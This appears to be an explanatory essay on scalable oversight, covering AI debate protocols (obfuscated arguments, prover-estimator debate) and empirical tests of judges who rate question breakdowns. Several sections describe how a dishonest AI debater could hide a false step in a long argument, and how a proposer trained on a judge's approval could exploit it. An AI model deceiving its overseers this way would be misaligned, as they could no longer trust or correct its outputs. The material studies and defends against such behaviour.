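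A quick test can show that the product of two huge primes isn't prime without revealing its factors, which nobody knows how to find quickly. Suppose a dishonest proposer claims that such a number is prime and divides the possible values of its smaller factor into 100 ranges, with a subclaim for each range that it contains no factor. Anyone who has run the test knows that exactly one subclaim is false, but nobody can say which one without factoring the number.

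If a judge can check only ten of the 100 subclaims and picks them at random, she finds the false one 10 per cent of the time. To find it 95 per cent of the time, she would have to check 95. If ten subclaims were false instead of one, ten random checks would find at least one of them about 67 per cent of the time.

An honest proposer may need an equally long argument, in which all 100 subclaims are true and the conclusion depends on every one. A dishonest opponent can then say that the argument contains a mistake it can't locate, which is what an honest opponent would say about the false argument. Checking a few steps hardly helps. If the judge starts out thinking the argument is as likely to be honest as not, checking ten subclaims and finding no mistake raises the chance that it is honest from 50 to only about 53 per cent.

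Barnes and Christiano don't think the prime-number case would fool anyone for long, because the honest side can explain the quick test to the judge. The problem is harder when the honest side can't explain its reason. Suppose a specialist who has seen thousands of patients is fairly sure that a patient is bleeding somewhere in her gut. The proposer splits "She isn't bleeding" into 100 subclaims, one for each short stretch of the gut. The specialist can't say which is false, and a judge without that experience has to weigh 100 plausible statements against the specialist's intuition.

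They also give a method for building such arguments. The proposer picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if its answer is wrong, argues that the subclaim supports the answer, and repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, ten of them will all be true only about once in 1,000 attempts, so the proposer can be nearly certain that at least one is false without knowing which.

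As far as the researchers could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. The honest arguments were no easier to judge. The researchers published parts of two of them, and less than half of one argument tree contained about 30 claims. The two sides disagreed so slightly about the final claims that the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest side, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

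They concluded that judges may be able to trust an argument only if random checking could expose it as wrong. The argument must be either small enough for judges to check most of it, or robust enough to hold unless many steps are wrong. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind, and that this limits both debate and iterated amplification.

### Prover-estimator debate

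*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the rules of debate so that nobody has to find the false step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published the first version in 2025. Three new co-authors found an error in the first version's main theorem and fixed it in the 2026 version.

One AI system, the prover, answers the question and breaks it down. The other, the estimator, only gives probabilities. A debate goes as follows:

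1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator states how likely the original claim is to be true.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim and for each combination of them.
4. The prover challenges one of these probabilities by choosing a subclaim and saying whether the estimate is too high or too low.
5. The prover splits the chosen subclaim in turn, and the process repeats for a fixed number of rounds. A person judges the last claim.

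In each round, the estimator's new probabilities imply a probability for the claim the prover just split. If this differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains points and the estimator loses the same number. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses points. In the last round, the person's verdict replaces the new probabilities. Later rounds are worth more points, so an honest prover that has lost points to a lying estimator can win them back when a later round exposes the lie.

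In the example with 100 subclaims, the estimator can defend the truth by being honest about its uncertainty. It says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the one, so it gives every subclaim a 99 per cent probability of being true. The prover has to challenge one of these figures, but it doesn't know where the mistake is either. It will almost certainly pick a true subclaim, for which the estimate is off by one percentage point, and so gain almost nothing.

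Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if the prover knows the right answers and its breakdown is stable, as defined below, it can secure a minimum average payoff whatever the estimator does. They also prove that for any prover strategy, some estimator using comparable computing power can cap the prover's average payoff at an amount that depends on how often the prover's answers are right. Training the prover for a higher payoff should therefore push it towards correct answers.

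"Comparable" here allows for a large overhead, because the bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Splitting a claim into 100 subclaims at once is therefore infeasible, and the prover would have to arrange them in small groups over several rounds.

### Stability

A breakdown is stable to degree ρ if the final answer has at most a probability ρε of changing when each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, regardless of how the errors are correlated. A low ρ means the argument is robust, because errors in the sub-answers are unlikely to change the final answer much more often than they occur.

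| Argument | What would overturn it | ρ | Chance that one well-chosen random check exposes a false conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 subclaims that must all be true | Any one error | 100 | At least 1% |
| 50 of 99 papers support a claim, and the majority decides | Any one of the 50 being wrong | 50 | At least 2% |
| Two-thirds of papers support a claim, and the majority decides | A quarter of the supporting papers being wrong | 4 | At least 25% |
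| Four iron answers, with tablets only for yes, yes, yes, no | Any one error | 4 | At least 25% |

If all 100 subclaims are true and the estimator is the dishonest one, it can still say that exactly one is false and give each a 99 per cent probability of being true. The honest prover knows this is wrong, but it can show only that any one figure is a single percentage point too low, so it gains almost nothing, just as the dishonest prover did. Splitting the subclaims into pairs doesn't help, because each round adds a factor of 2 and the factors multiply. Over the seven rounds needed for 100 subclaims, they come to 2^7, or 128.

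So the method needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Without it, a prover with a correct but delicate argument loses, while a prover with a false argument still can't gain from it. If the judge rejects whatever the prover fails to win, instability makes her miss good answers but doesn't make her accept bad ones. In the doctor's case, refusing sound advice can also hurt a patient.

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a shorter account of the first version, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) report that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the basic claims. They leave open how often that is true in practice and whether a human judge can tell if evidence is independent. For example, ten drug trials that recruited patients in the same flawed way may provide little more evidence than one trial.

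A newer protocol uses the same idea more simply. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the first debater gives both the subclaims and their answers. If the second debater shows that the breakdown is too sensitive, the first loses at once. Otherwise, the second picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If the original claim is false, one run through d levels exposes it with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

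With 99 subclaims per split, three levels and a ρ of 4, about 190 runs give a 95 per cent chance of exposing a false claim. Checking the whole tree would mean examining about 970,000 claims. The guarantee also holds for each individual question, which is what a doctor with one patient needs, while the prover-estimator result holds only on average over many questions.

Li and colleagues also prove that no method that uses human judgement only by asking for verdicts can do much better. For the 100 subclaims that must all be true, a checker who wants to be right 95 per cent of the time needs at least 90 verdicts. So Barnes and Christiano's problem remains, and the new protocol rejects arguments of that kind.

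The doctor most needs to know whether the question was split soundly, but the proofs for both protocols assume that every split is sound, and Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify this. If a judge wrongly accepted the four-question iron breakdown, the prover could answer all four questions truthfully and win with bad advice. The earlier debate rules that Barnes and Christiano used do let a debater dispute which answer the subanswers favour. A debater who knew about bleeding could raise it there, but the judge would still have to recognise that it mattered.

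### Criticism and a first test

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's account, Barnes praised the technical work but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always seen the difficulty as telling honest arguments from dishonest ones. A judge who ignores every argument that might be obfuscated can avoid being fooled, but will also ignore honest arguments that look the same. Barnes didn't think the protocol solved her original examples. She saw more hope in finding that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice, or in a protocol that can detect when the debaters would know where a flaw was.

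Irving agreed with her. In reply to another commenter, he said the protocol needs some assurance that the estimator has the prover's knowledge, which is a reasonable assumption when both are copies of one model. A stronger prover could steer the debate in ways the estimator couldn't counter. He also accepted that a systematic bias in human judgement could spoil the result even if the debate worked as intended.

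Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train AI models on the protocol in *When Debate Fails*. Their prover and estimator both started as a one-billion-parameter language model, and they debated answers to reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Larger models decided whether the final claims were true. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent without a clear upward trend, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator answered close to 50 per cent every time.

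Guan and Hou describe the failure as structural and not just a matter of scale, yet they also list the small models and shallow debates among its likely causes. They say the failure doesn't refute the theory, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments. The models were tiny by 2026 standards, so the experiment is weak evidence about what better models could do. It does suggest that a model must be able to write a sensible breakdown before rewards like these can teach it to write an honest one.

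### Whether good parts make a good whole

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a broader objection to dividing up thought this way when he criticised Christiano's plan to build a capable system out of many limited, well-intentioned agents. He argues that the agents' good intentions apply only to what they understand. If each agent works for a day on a fragment and nobody sees the whole, the agents could carry out a computation that none of them would approve of.

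Yudkowsky draws a comparison with John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but answers messages in Chinese by following a rulebook. He accepts that the room as a whole could understand Chinese. But the person inside could not express their own taste when the room ordered from a restaurant. Similarly, a crowd of people who each learn a little algebra in a day might carry out an advanced mathematical technique without being able to tell whether someone was using it for good or evil.

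Christiano replied that he doesn't assume that a system made of good parts will be good. In his view, a system becomes harmful because some process inside it searches for harmful results. He wants to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing one, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful search, and that the plan would then face the original problem again. He thought the underlying disagreement was about how far thinking can be divided, and wanted to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

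This reply reasonably answers the fear of a hidden, hostile search, but a group of helpers can also fail simply by leaving something out. Honest helpers could answer all four iron questions correctly without anyone noticing that the patient was still bleeding. Most of the false claims that passed in Ought's film-review experiment got through this way. To prevent this, at least one helper has to look at how the parts fit together and know enough about the subject to notice what is missing.

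## Testing judges on questions whose answers are known

The doctor can measure how well a judge notices a missing question. She collects old cases in which someone eventually found the cause, hides the diagnosis, and has the judge rate several breakdowns of each case. Helpers then answer the subquestions from the early records, a program applies the combining rules, and she compares the resulting advice with what the diagnosis called for. If the breakdowns the judge rated highly led to better advice, she has some reason to trust the judge on a patient whose diagnosis nobody knows yet. Ought's film-review experiment was similar in that the researchers knew which claims were true and the participants didn't.

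The judge should compare breakdowns of the same case. Otherwise a judge who gives high ratings to easy cases will look skilled, because easy cases tend to turn out well. The doctor should assign helpers at random, so that a breakdown doesn't get credit for a skilled helper's work. Whoever writes the breakdowns shouldn't know the diagnosis, or they will ask about bleeding more often in the cases where they know it matters.

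In the simplest version of the test, the judge sees two breakdowns of each case and picks the one it expects to lead to better advice. A judge that guesses will be right half the time on average, but its score on 100 pairs will fall between 40 and 60 per cent about 95 per cent of the time. With 400 pairs, that range narrows to 45 to 55 per cent.

Tests can easily miss rare failures. Suppose one tired patient in 20 is bleeding. The four-question breakdown gives good advice to the other 19, so it scores 95 per cent, and a judge who prefers it to a version that asks about bleeding loses hardly any marks. A set of 20 old cases has a 36 per cent chance of including no bleeding patient. The doctor should add extra cases of bleeding, then adjust the results for how common bleeding is.

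### Defining quality by effect

Khan, Kumar BG and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Question Decomposition for Zero-Shot VQA*, studied breakdowns of questions about images. They found it hard to measure whether a subquestion was "simpler" than the main question or "logically related" to it, so they defined quality by effect. A breakdown D of a question q is good if it makes the answering model more likely to give the correct answer a:

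P(a | q, D) > P(a | q)

For example, D is good if seeing the subquestions and their answers raises the model's probability for the correct answer from 40 to 70 per cent. In practice, they counted a breakdown as good if the model then gave the correct answer.

This definition is useful only for testing, because both sides of the formula contain the correct answer. If the doctor's assistant becomes more confident in "yes" after working through the four iron questions, the doctor can't tell whether the breakdown helped or misled it.

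Measuring effects also exposes harm that a judge might overlook. Khan and colleagues counted how often a breakdown corrected a wrong answer and how often it made a right one wrong. On one set of questions that require outside knowledge, breakdowns from a very small proposer corrected 12.5 per cent of a larger model's wrong answers but turned 28.1 per cent of its right ones wrong. The larger model had been right about half the time, so breaking down every question would have lowered its accuracy by about 8 percentage points. Breaking down only the questions where the model had low confidence worked better. However, the reported gains use the best confidence threshold for each dataset, which the researchers could find only because they had the answers.

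A breakdown can also raise a model's accuracy when much of it makes no sense. In one test, a model had to say whether a caption described a picture. It scored 46.5 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, and gained as much as 22 points after reading subquestions from very small models, many of which were gibberish. In another test, human-written subquestions and answers raised a model's accuracy from 79.1 to 89.8 per cent, and the same words in scrambled order still raised it to 86.0.

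A sensible judge would reject the gibberish and be scored as wrong on this test. The effect depends on both the breakdown and the answering model, so a fair test of a judge should use several answerers, preferably including people.

### Assistive value

In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), human programmers tried to repair programs that GPT-4 had written for difficult competition problems, often with mistakes. Before the repair, a model could split the program into smaller functions, each with its own subtask and description. The researchers used test cases to check that the split program gave the same outputs as the original, including the wrong ones. Any difference in how the repair went should therefore come from the breakdown or from differences between the programmers.

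They call their measure of quality assistive value:

η = ∫₀ᵀ eval(Aₜ) dt

Here Aₜ is the program after t minutes of repair, eval is the share of tests it passes, and T is the total time. The formula adds up this share over the whole repair, so a faster repair and a better final result both raise the value. Suppose a program passes 40 per cent of its tests at first and a programmer has 30 minutes to repair it. With one breakdown, the programmer gets it to 80 per cent after 10 minutes, for a value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 20. With another, the same improvement takes 25 minutes, and the value is 0.4 × 25 + 0.8 × 5 = 14.

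The study took 177 hours of work by 30 programmers. Eleven were experts, including six medallists from national or international olympiads. The other 19 could solve medium-level practice problems but rarely hard ones.

To learn what makes a breakdown helpful, the researchers generated five breakdowns of each training program, measured their assistive value and asked the programmers what had helped or hindered them. They then chose five pairs, each with a more helpful and a less helpful breakdown and comments that explained the difference. These examples went into the prompts for a three-step method:

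1. Critique: a model predicts what a programmer would dislike about a breakdown.
2. Refine: a model rewrites the breakdown to deal with the critique.
3. Rank: a model compares the rewritten versions and picks the one it expects to help most.

The advice in one example critique is to split a program by its logical steps instead of its syntax, and to put boundary conditions (special cases such as an empty list) in their own functions. In one test problem, the method did this for two boundary conditions, and programmers quickly noticed that a third was missing. This is encouraging for the doctor, because a good layout helped people see an omission.

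With the breakdowns, non-experts completely repaired 63.3 per cent of the programs on 30 test problems, up from 30.0 per cent without them. Experts improved from 56.7 to 90.0 per cent. Non-experts with the breakdowns therefore did about as well as experts without them, and they reached a 68 per cent pass rate in 12 minutes instead of 40. Nearly all the benefit came on hard problems. The breakdowns also raised GPT-4's accuracy at judging its own programs from 10.2 to 42.9 per cent on one set of problems.

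A simple rule that turned every loop and every "if" into its own function did much less well than the learned method. It produced more and simpler functions but didn't help people much. Its breakdowns scored best on the usual software-engineering measures, so a judge who relied on those measures would have chosen the less helpful breakdowns.

Wen and colleagues also tested judges directly. Each judge saw two breakdowns of the same program and predicted which had the higher assistive value.

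| Judge | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Programmers' intuition, majority of three | 49.5% |
| Rule: choose the program with the simpler parts | 48.4% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, no examples | 54.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, with examples in its prompt | 62.5% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 66.7% |
| GPT-4, with examples in its prompt | 78.1% |

The programmers were right 49.5 per cent of the time when predicting which breakdowns would help programmers, which is no better than chance. They could tell afterwards, when those who had finished a repair rated the learned breakdowns as much more helpful than the alternatives. But a judge gives an approval score before seeing any outcome, so the 49.5 per cent is the relevant figure for a human judge. Nobody repaired the same problem twice, so some of the difference between two breakdowns must have come from the people who worked on them, and even a perfect judge might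 not have reached 100 per cent.

The AI results come from models that are now far out of date, and current ones may well predict better. The human result doesn't have this problem, but it comes from one kind of task. The programmers were judging how to present an existing program, while the doctor has to judge which questions to ask.

An earlier study of quite different questions gives partial support. Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022), in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, asked people to judge whether a model's answers were correct, as half of them were. People who saw only the question and the answer judged correctly 58.2 per cent of the time. Adding subquestions from a separate system didn't help by itself, but adding the model's answers to them as well raised accuracy to 63.5 per cent.

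The researchers then compared breakdowns from four sources and had other participants rank the sources for form, relevance and informativeness. The participants' favourite source was also the most helpful. But breakdowns from the DecompRC system, which they ranked last on all three criteria, led to 57.7 per cent correct judgements, against 53.1 per cent for the system ranked just above it. DecompRC's subquestions were clumsily worded, which probably bothered the people ranking them more than the people using them.

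### Judging with and without a reference plan

More recent evidence on AI judges comes from *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (Nathan, Guha and Kumar, 2026), which studied plans for answering business questions in call centres, such as how escalation rates differ by time zone. Each plan breaks a question into steps, which can query a database, search call transcripts or have a language model combine earlier results.

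For each of 80 questions, people compared three successive versions of a plan on seven criteria. The researchers then measured how often an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, ordered the versions the same way. The judge worked with or without a reference plan that people had checked, and it scored the criteria either all in one prompt or each in a separate prompt. The table shows the percentage agreement with people.

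| Criterion | No reference, together | No reference, separately | Reference, together | Reference, separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dependencies | 63 | 96 | 68 | 97 |
| Correct format | 39 | 93 | 54 | 94 |
| Each step is one doable action | 58 | 73 | 60 | 79 |
| Plan would answer the question | 40 | 76 | 48 | 85 |
| No repetition | 53 | 86 | 56 | 89 |
| Tool suits the instruction | 49 | 65 | 53 | 81 |
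| Uses both data sources where needed | 12 | 60 | 43 | 94 |
| Average | 45 | 78 | 54 | 89 |

Separating the criteria raised average agreement by more than 30 points, and the reference added about 10 more. A judge without a reference can therefore recover much of the lost accuracy by considering one criterion at a time.

The exception is the last criterion, which covers omissions. A plan fails if it consults only the database when the transcripts also matter, or the reverse. On this criterion, the judge agreed with people 60 per cent of the time without a reference and 94 per cent with one. As with the iron breakdown, nothing in the plan itself shows that something is missing.

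Giving the judge a reference probably helps somewhat less than the results suggest. The reference was the final version of each plan, and it seems to have been one of the three versions being compared, so the judge could sometimes do well just by spotting the version that matched it. Agreement with people is also a weaker test than effect on the answer, especially given the programmers' 49.5 per cent.

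Nathan and colleagues ran a small test of whether plans improve answers. Systems answered 200 questions with human-annotated plans, with AI-written plans or with no plan, and an AI judge marked the answers. The win rates were 58.7 per cent for the human-annotated plans, 42.8 per cent for no plan and 33.3 per cent for the AI-written plans. The human-annotated plans also had higher plan scores than the AI-written ones, so plan scores and win rates ranked the two kinds of plan in the same order. But even the best AI-written plan a judge could choose might have led to worse answers than no plan, and a test that only compares plans with one another could not detect this.

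### Whether plan scores predict success

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared plan scores with results much more closely. Their agents carried out 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated environment, using five planning methods. In predefined planning, the agent writes a full plan and follows it. In sequential planning, it revises the plan after each step. Hierarchical planning splits the task into subgoals for separate workers, and search tries several plans and keeps the most promising attempt. In the fifth method, an ordinary agent receives a plan but is free to ignore it. An AI judge rated each plan from 0 to 3.

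| Way of planning | DeepSeek-V4: plan score | DeepSeek-V4: success | Qwen3.6: plan score | Qwen3.6: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predefined | 2.75 | 55% | 2.44 | 56% |
| Sequential | 2.84 | 64% | 2.66 | 68% |
| Hierarchical | 2.72 | 85% | 2.82 | 74% |
| Search | 2.53 | 91% | 1.94 | 79% |
| Plan given to an ordinary agent | 2.84 | 48% | 2.76 | 54% |

With both models, search had the lowest plan scores and the highest success. Within each way of planning, the correlation between a plan's score and success on the task was never stronger than 0.181 and was often slightly negative. Even where the correlation was strongest, the score accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in success.

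The weak correlation may have causes other than a bad judge. Most plans scored close to the maximum of 3, which left little variation to correlate with success. Search gets several attempts, so it can succeed even if most of its plans are mediocre. Ordinary agents also often departed from their plans. In three of the four test environments, they kept to the declared structure in only about 12 to 45 per cent of runs, depending on the model. But the correlation was just as weak for methods that forced the agent to follow its plan, so these departures can't be the whole explanation. Whatever the cause, a high score for a plan in isolation was almost useless for predicting whether that plan would work.

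In the same experiment, Oota and colleagues ran every way of planning on every task and recorded which ones succeeded, so anyone can score many judges' choices against the record without running the agents again. When DeepSeek-V4 itself chose how to plan, it succeeded on 72 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks. Choosing at random among the four structured methods would have given about 74 per cent, and always choosing search would have given 92. As with the programming breakdowns, a few worked examples helped, raising DeepSeek-V4's success rate to 79 per cent.

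A record like this can also overstate the value of good judgement. DeepSeek-V4 would have scored 95 per cent if the best method for each task had been chosen with hindsight, but part of that score comes from having four chances to succeed. In three environments, three retries of the single best method came within about 3 points of that score. Testers should therefore compare a judge's choices with simply retrying.

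### When breaking a question down helps

Choosing among breakdowns matters little if they rarely improve answers. The question-answering evidence on whether they do comes mostly from older models and depends heavily on the setting.

Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*, trained a model to break each HotpotQA question into two simpler ones without human-written examples. Adding the subquestions and their answers raised a question-answering model's score from 77.0 to 80.1 on the standard questions. The gains were 10 and 11 points on two harder versions of the test.

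They then removed parts of the input to see what had helped. The final model normally received each subquestion along with the whole sentence that contained its answer. With the sentences but no subquestions, it scored 80.2, just as high as with both. With the subquestions but no sub-answers, it scored 76.9, no better than without a breakdown. The breakdown had helped by finding the right sentences, and the final model didn't need to see the subquestions.

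*When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (Wei, Lawrie and colleagues, 2022) looked at cases where the model already has the relevant text. Human-written breakdowns helped models that had little or no training on the task. After between 100 and 500 training examples, depending on the model, answering directly worked as well or better. The models seem to have learned the intermediate steps from those examples.

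The researchers also examined 50 answers that had been marked wrong after a model worked through a breakdown. In 40 per cent, an early mistake had carried through to the end. In 18 per cent, only the last step was wrong. In the remaining 42 per cent, the answer key was at fault, usually because it left out an acceptable form of the answer. "Known" answers therefore need checking too, or a judge may lose marks for approving a good breakdown.

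In a 2006 review quoted by niplav (2024), an online writer, Lawrence and colleagues found surprisingly little research from the previous 25 years on whether people forecast better by breaking a forecast into parts. Forecasters can multiply the parts, such as the size of a market and a company's share of it, or add them, such as sales in three regions. Only a few studies had compared the results with forecasts that people made as a whole. Two studies in the review found gains, one from estimating trend, seasonal and random components separately, and the other from estimating the effects of several special events one at a time. But Lawrence and colleagues also warn that breaking a forecast down can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if the extra judgements tire people out.

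A forecaster may estimate the probability of a single event by listing the conditions it requires, estimating the probability of each one given the earlier ones, and multiplying. Critics argue that this reliably gives too low a figure. Suppose an event has five conditions, each with a true probability of 90 per cent given the ones before it. The event then has a 59 per cent chance of happening, but a forecaster who puts each condition at 80 per cent will arrive at only 33 per cent. The result will also be too low if the event could happen without meeting all five conditions, which is another kind of incomplete breakdown.

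niplav expected this problem to make GPT-4's forecasts worse, and tested it on 100 questions that were settled after the model's training. The opposite happened. Multiplying conditions gave an average log score of −0.206, compared with −0.439 for direct forecasts, where 0 is perfect. However, the direct prompt allowed the model to write only a number, while the other had it reason through a list. The gain may have come from thinking for longer, as niplav suspects. Lower probabilities would also have helped if most of the events didn't happen. A fairer comparison would let the direct forecaster reason at the same length.

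### What carries over to questions without answers

Test questions are likely to be easier than the questions that most need a judge, because somebody has already answered them. A judge's average score can therefore hide poor performance on harder questions. Krumdick and colleagues found that an AI judge's own reference answers helped only on questions it could already answer. Testers should therefore report results separately for questions that the judge can't answer alone. If a judge picks the better breakdown 85 per cent of the time on questions it can answer and 60 per cent on the rest, the lower figure is the better guide to how it will do on the questions that most need a judge. The programming breakdowns helped most on hard problems, which is encouraging, but choosing the right breakdown could still be more difficult on harder problems.

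The wording of many test questions also shows how to break them down, as it did in Han and Gardent's. A judge can do well on these questions by checking that each part of the sentence has a matching subquestion, but that check wouldn't reveal that a question about bleeding is missing. To test whether a judge notices such omissions, the doctor needs old cases where the question didn't mention the decisive fact, such as illnesses that several doctors missed. Old engineering failures with a known cause might serve the same purpose.

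An AI judge may also have seen the answers in its training data. It may then favour any breakdown that mentions the right cause, which it couldn't do for a new patient. Unpublished cases avoid this, as do questions about events after the model's training, like those in niplav's test.

A proposer that has trained against the judge is the hardest thing to reproduce in a test. In all the tests above, the people or models that wrote the breakdowns had no practice at scoring well with the judge under test, and GPT-4's 78.1 per cent accuracy applies to breakdowns of that kind. Wen and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning as a next step. If the ranking model supplied the reward, its accuracy on the new breakdowns could fall far below 78 per cent.

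Researchers can test for this because they know the answers. They would train a proposer on the judge's approval alone, and use the hidden answers to check at intervals whether its breakdowns are still improving. Gao and colleagues did much the same with a large model in place of the true answers, and found the point where further optimisation made results worse. That point may come sooner on questions without known answers, where a proposer can also make claims that nobody can check.

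A simpler version needs no training. The doctor can ask a colleague to write breakdowns of old bleeding cases that look as careful as possible but omit any question about blood loss, then mix them with honest ones. The share of these flawed breakdowns that the judge catches probably predicts how well it will handle a trained proposer better than its score on ordinary pairs does.
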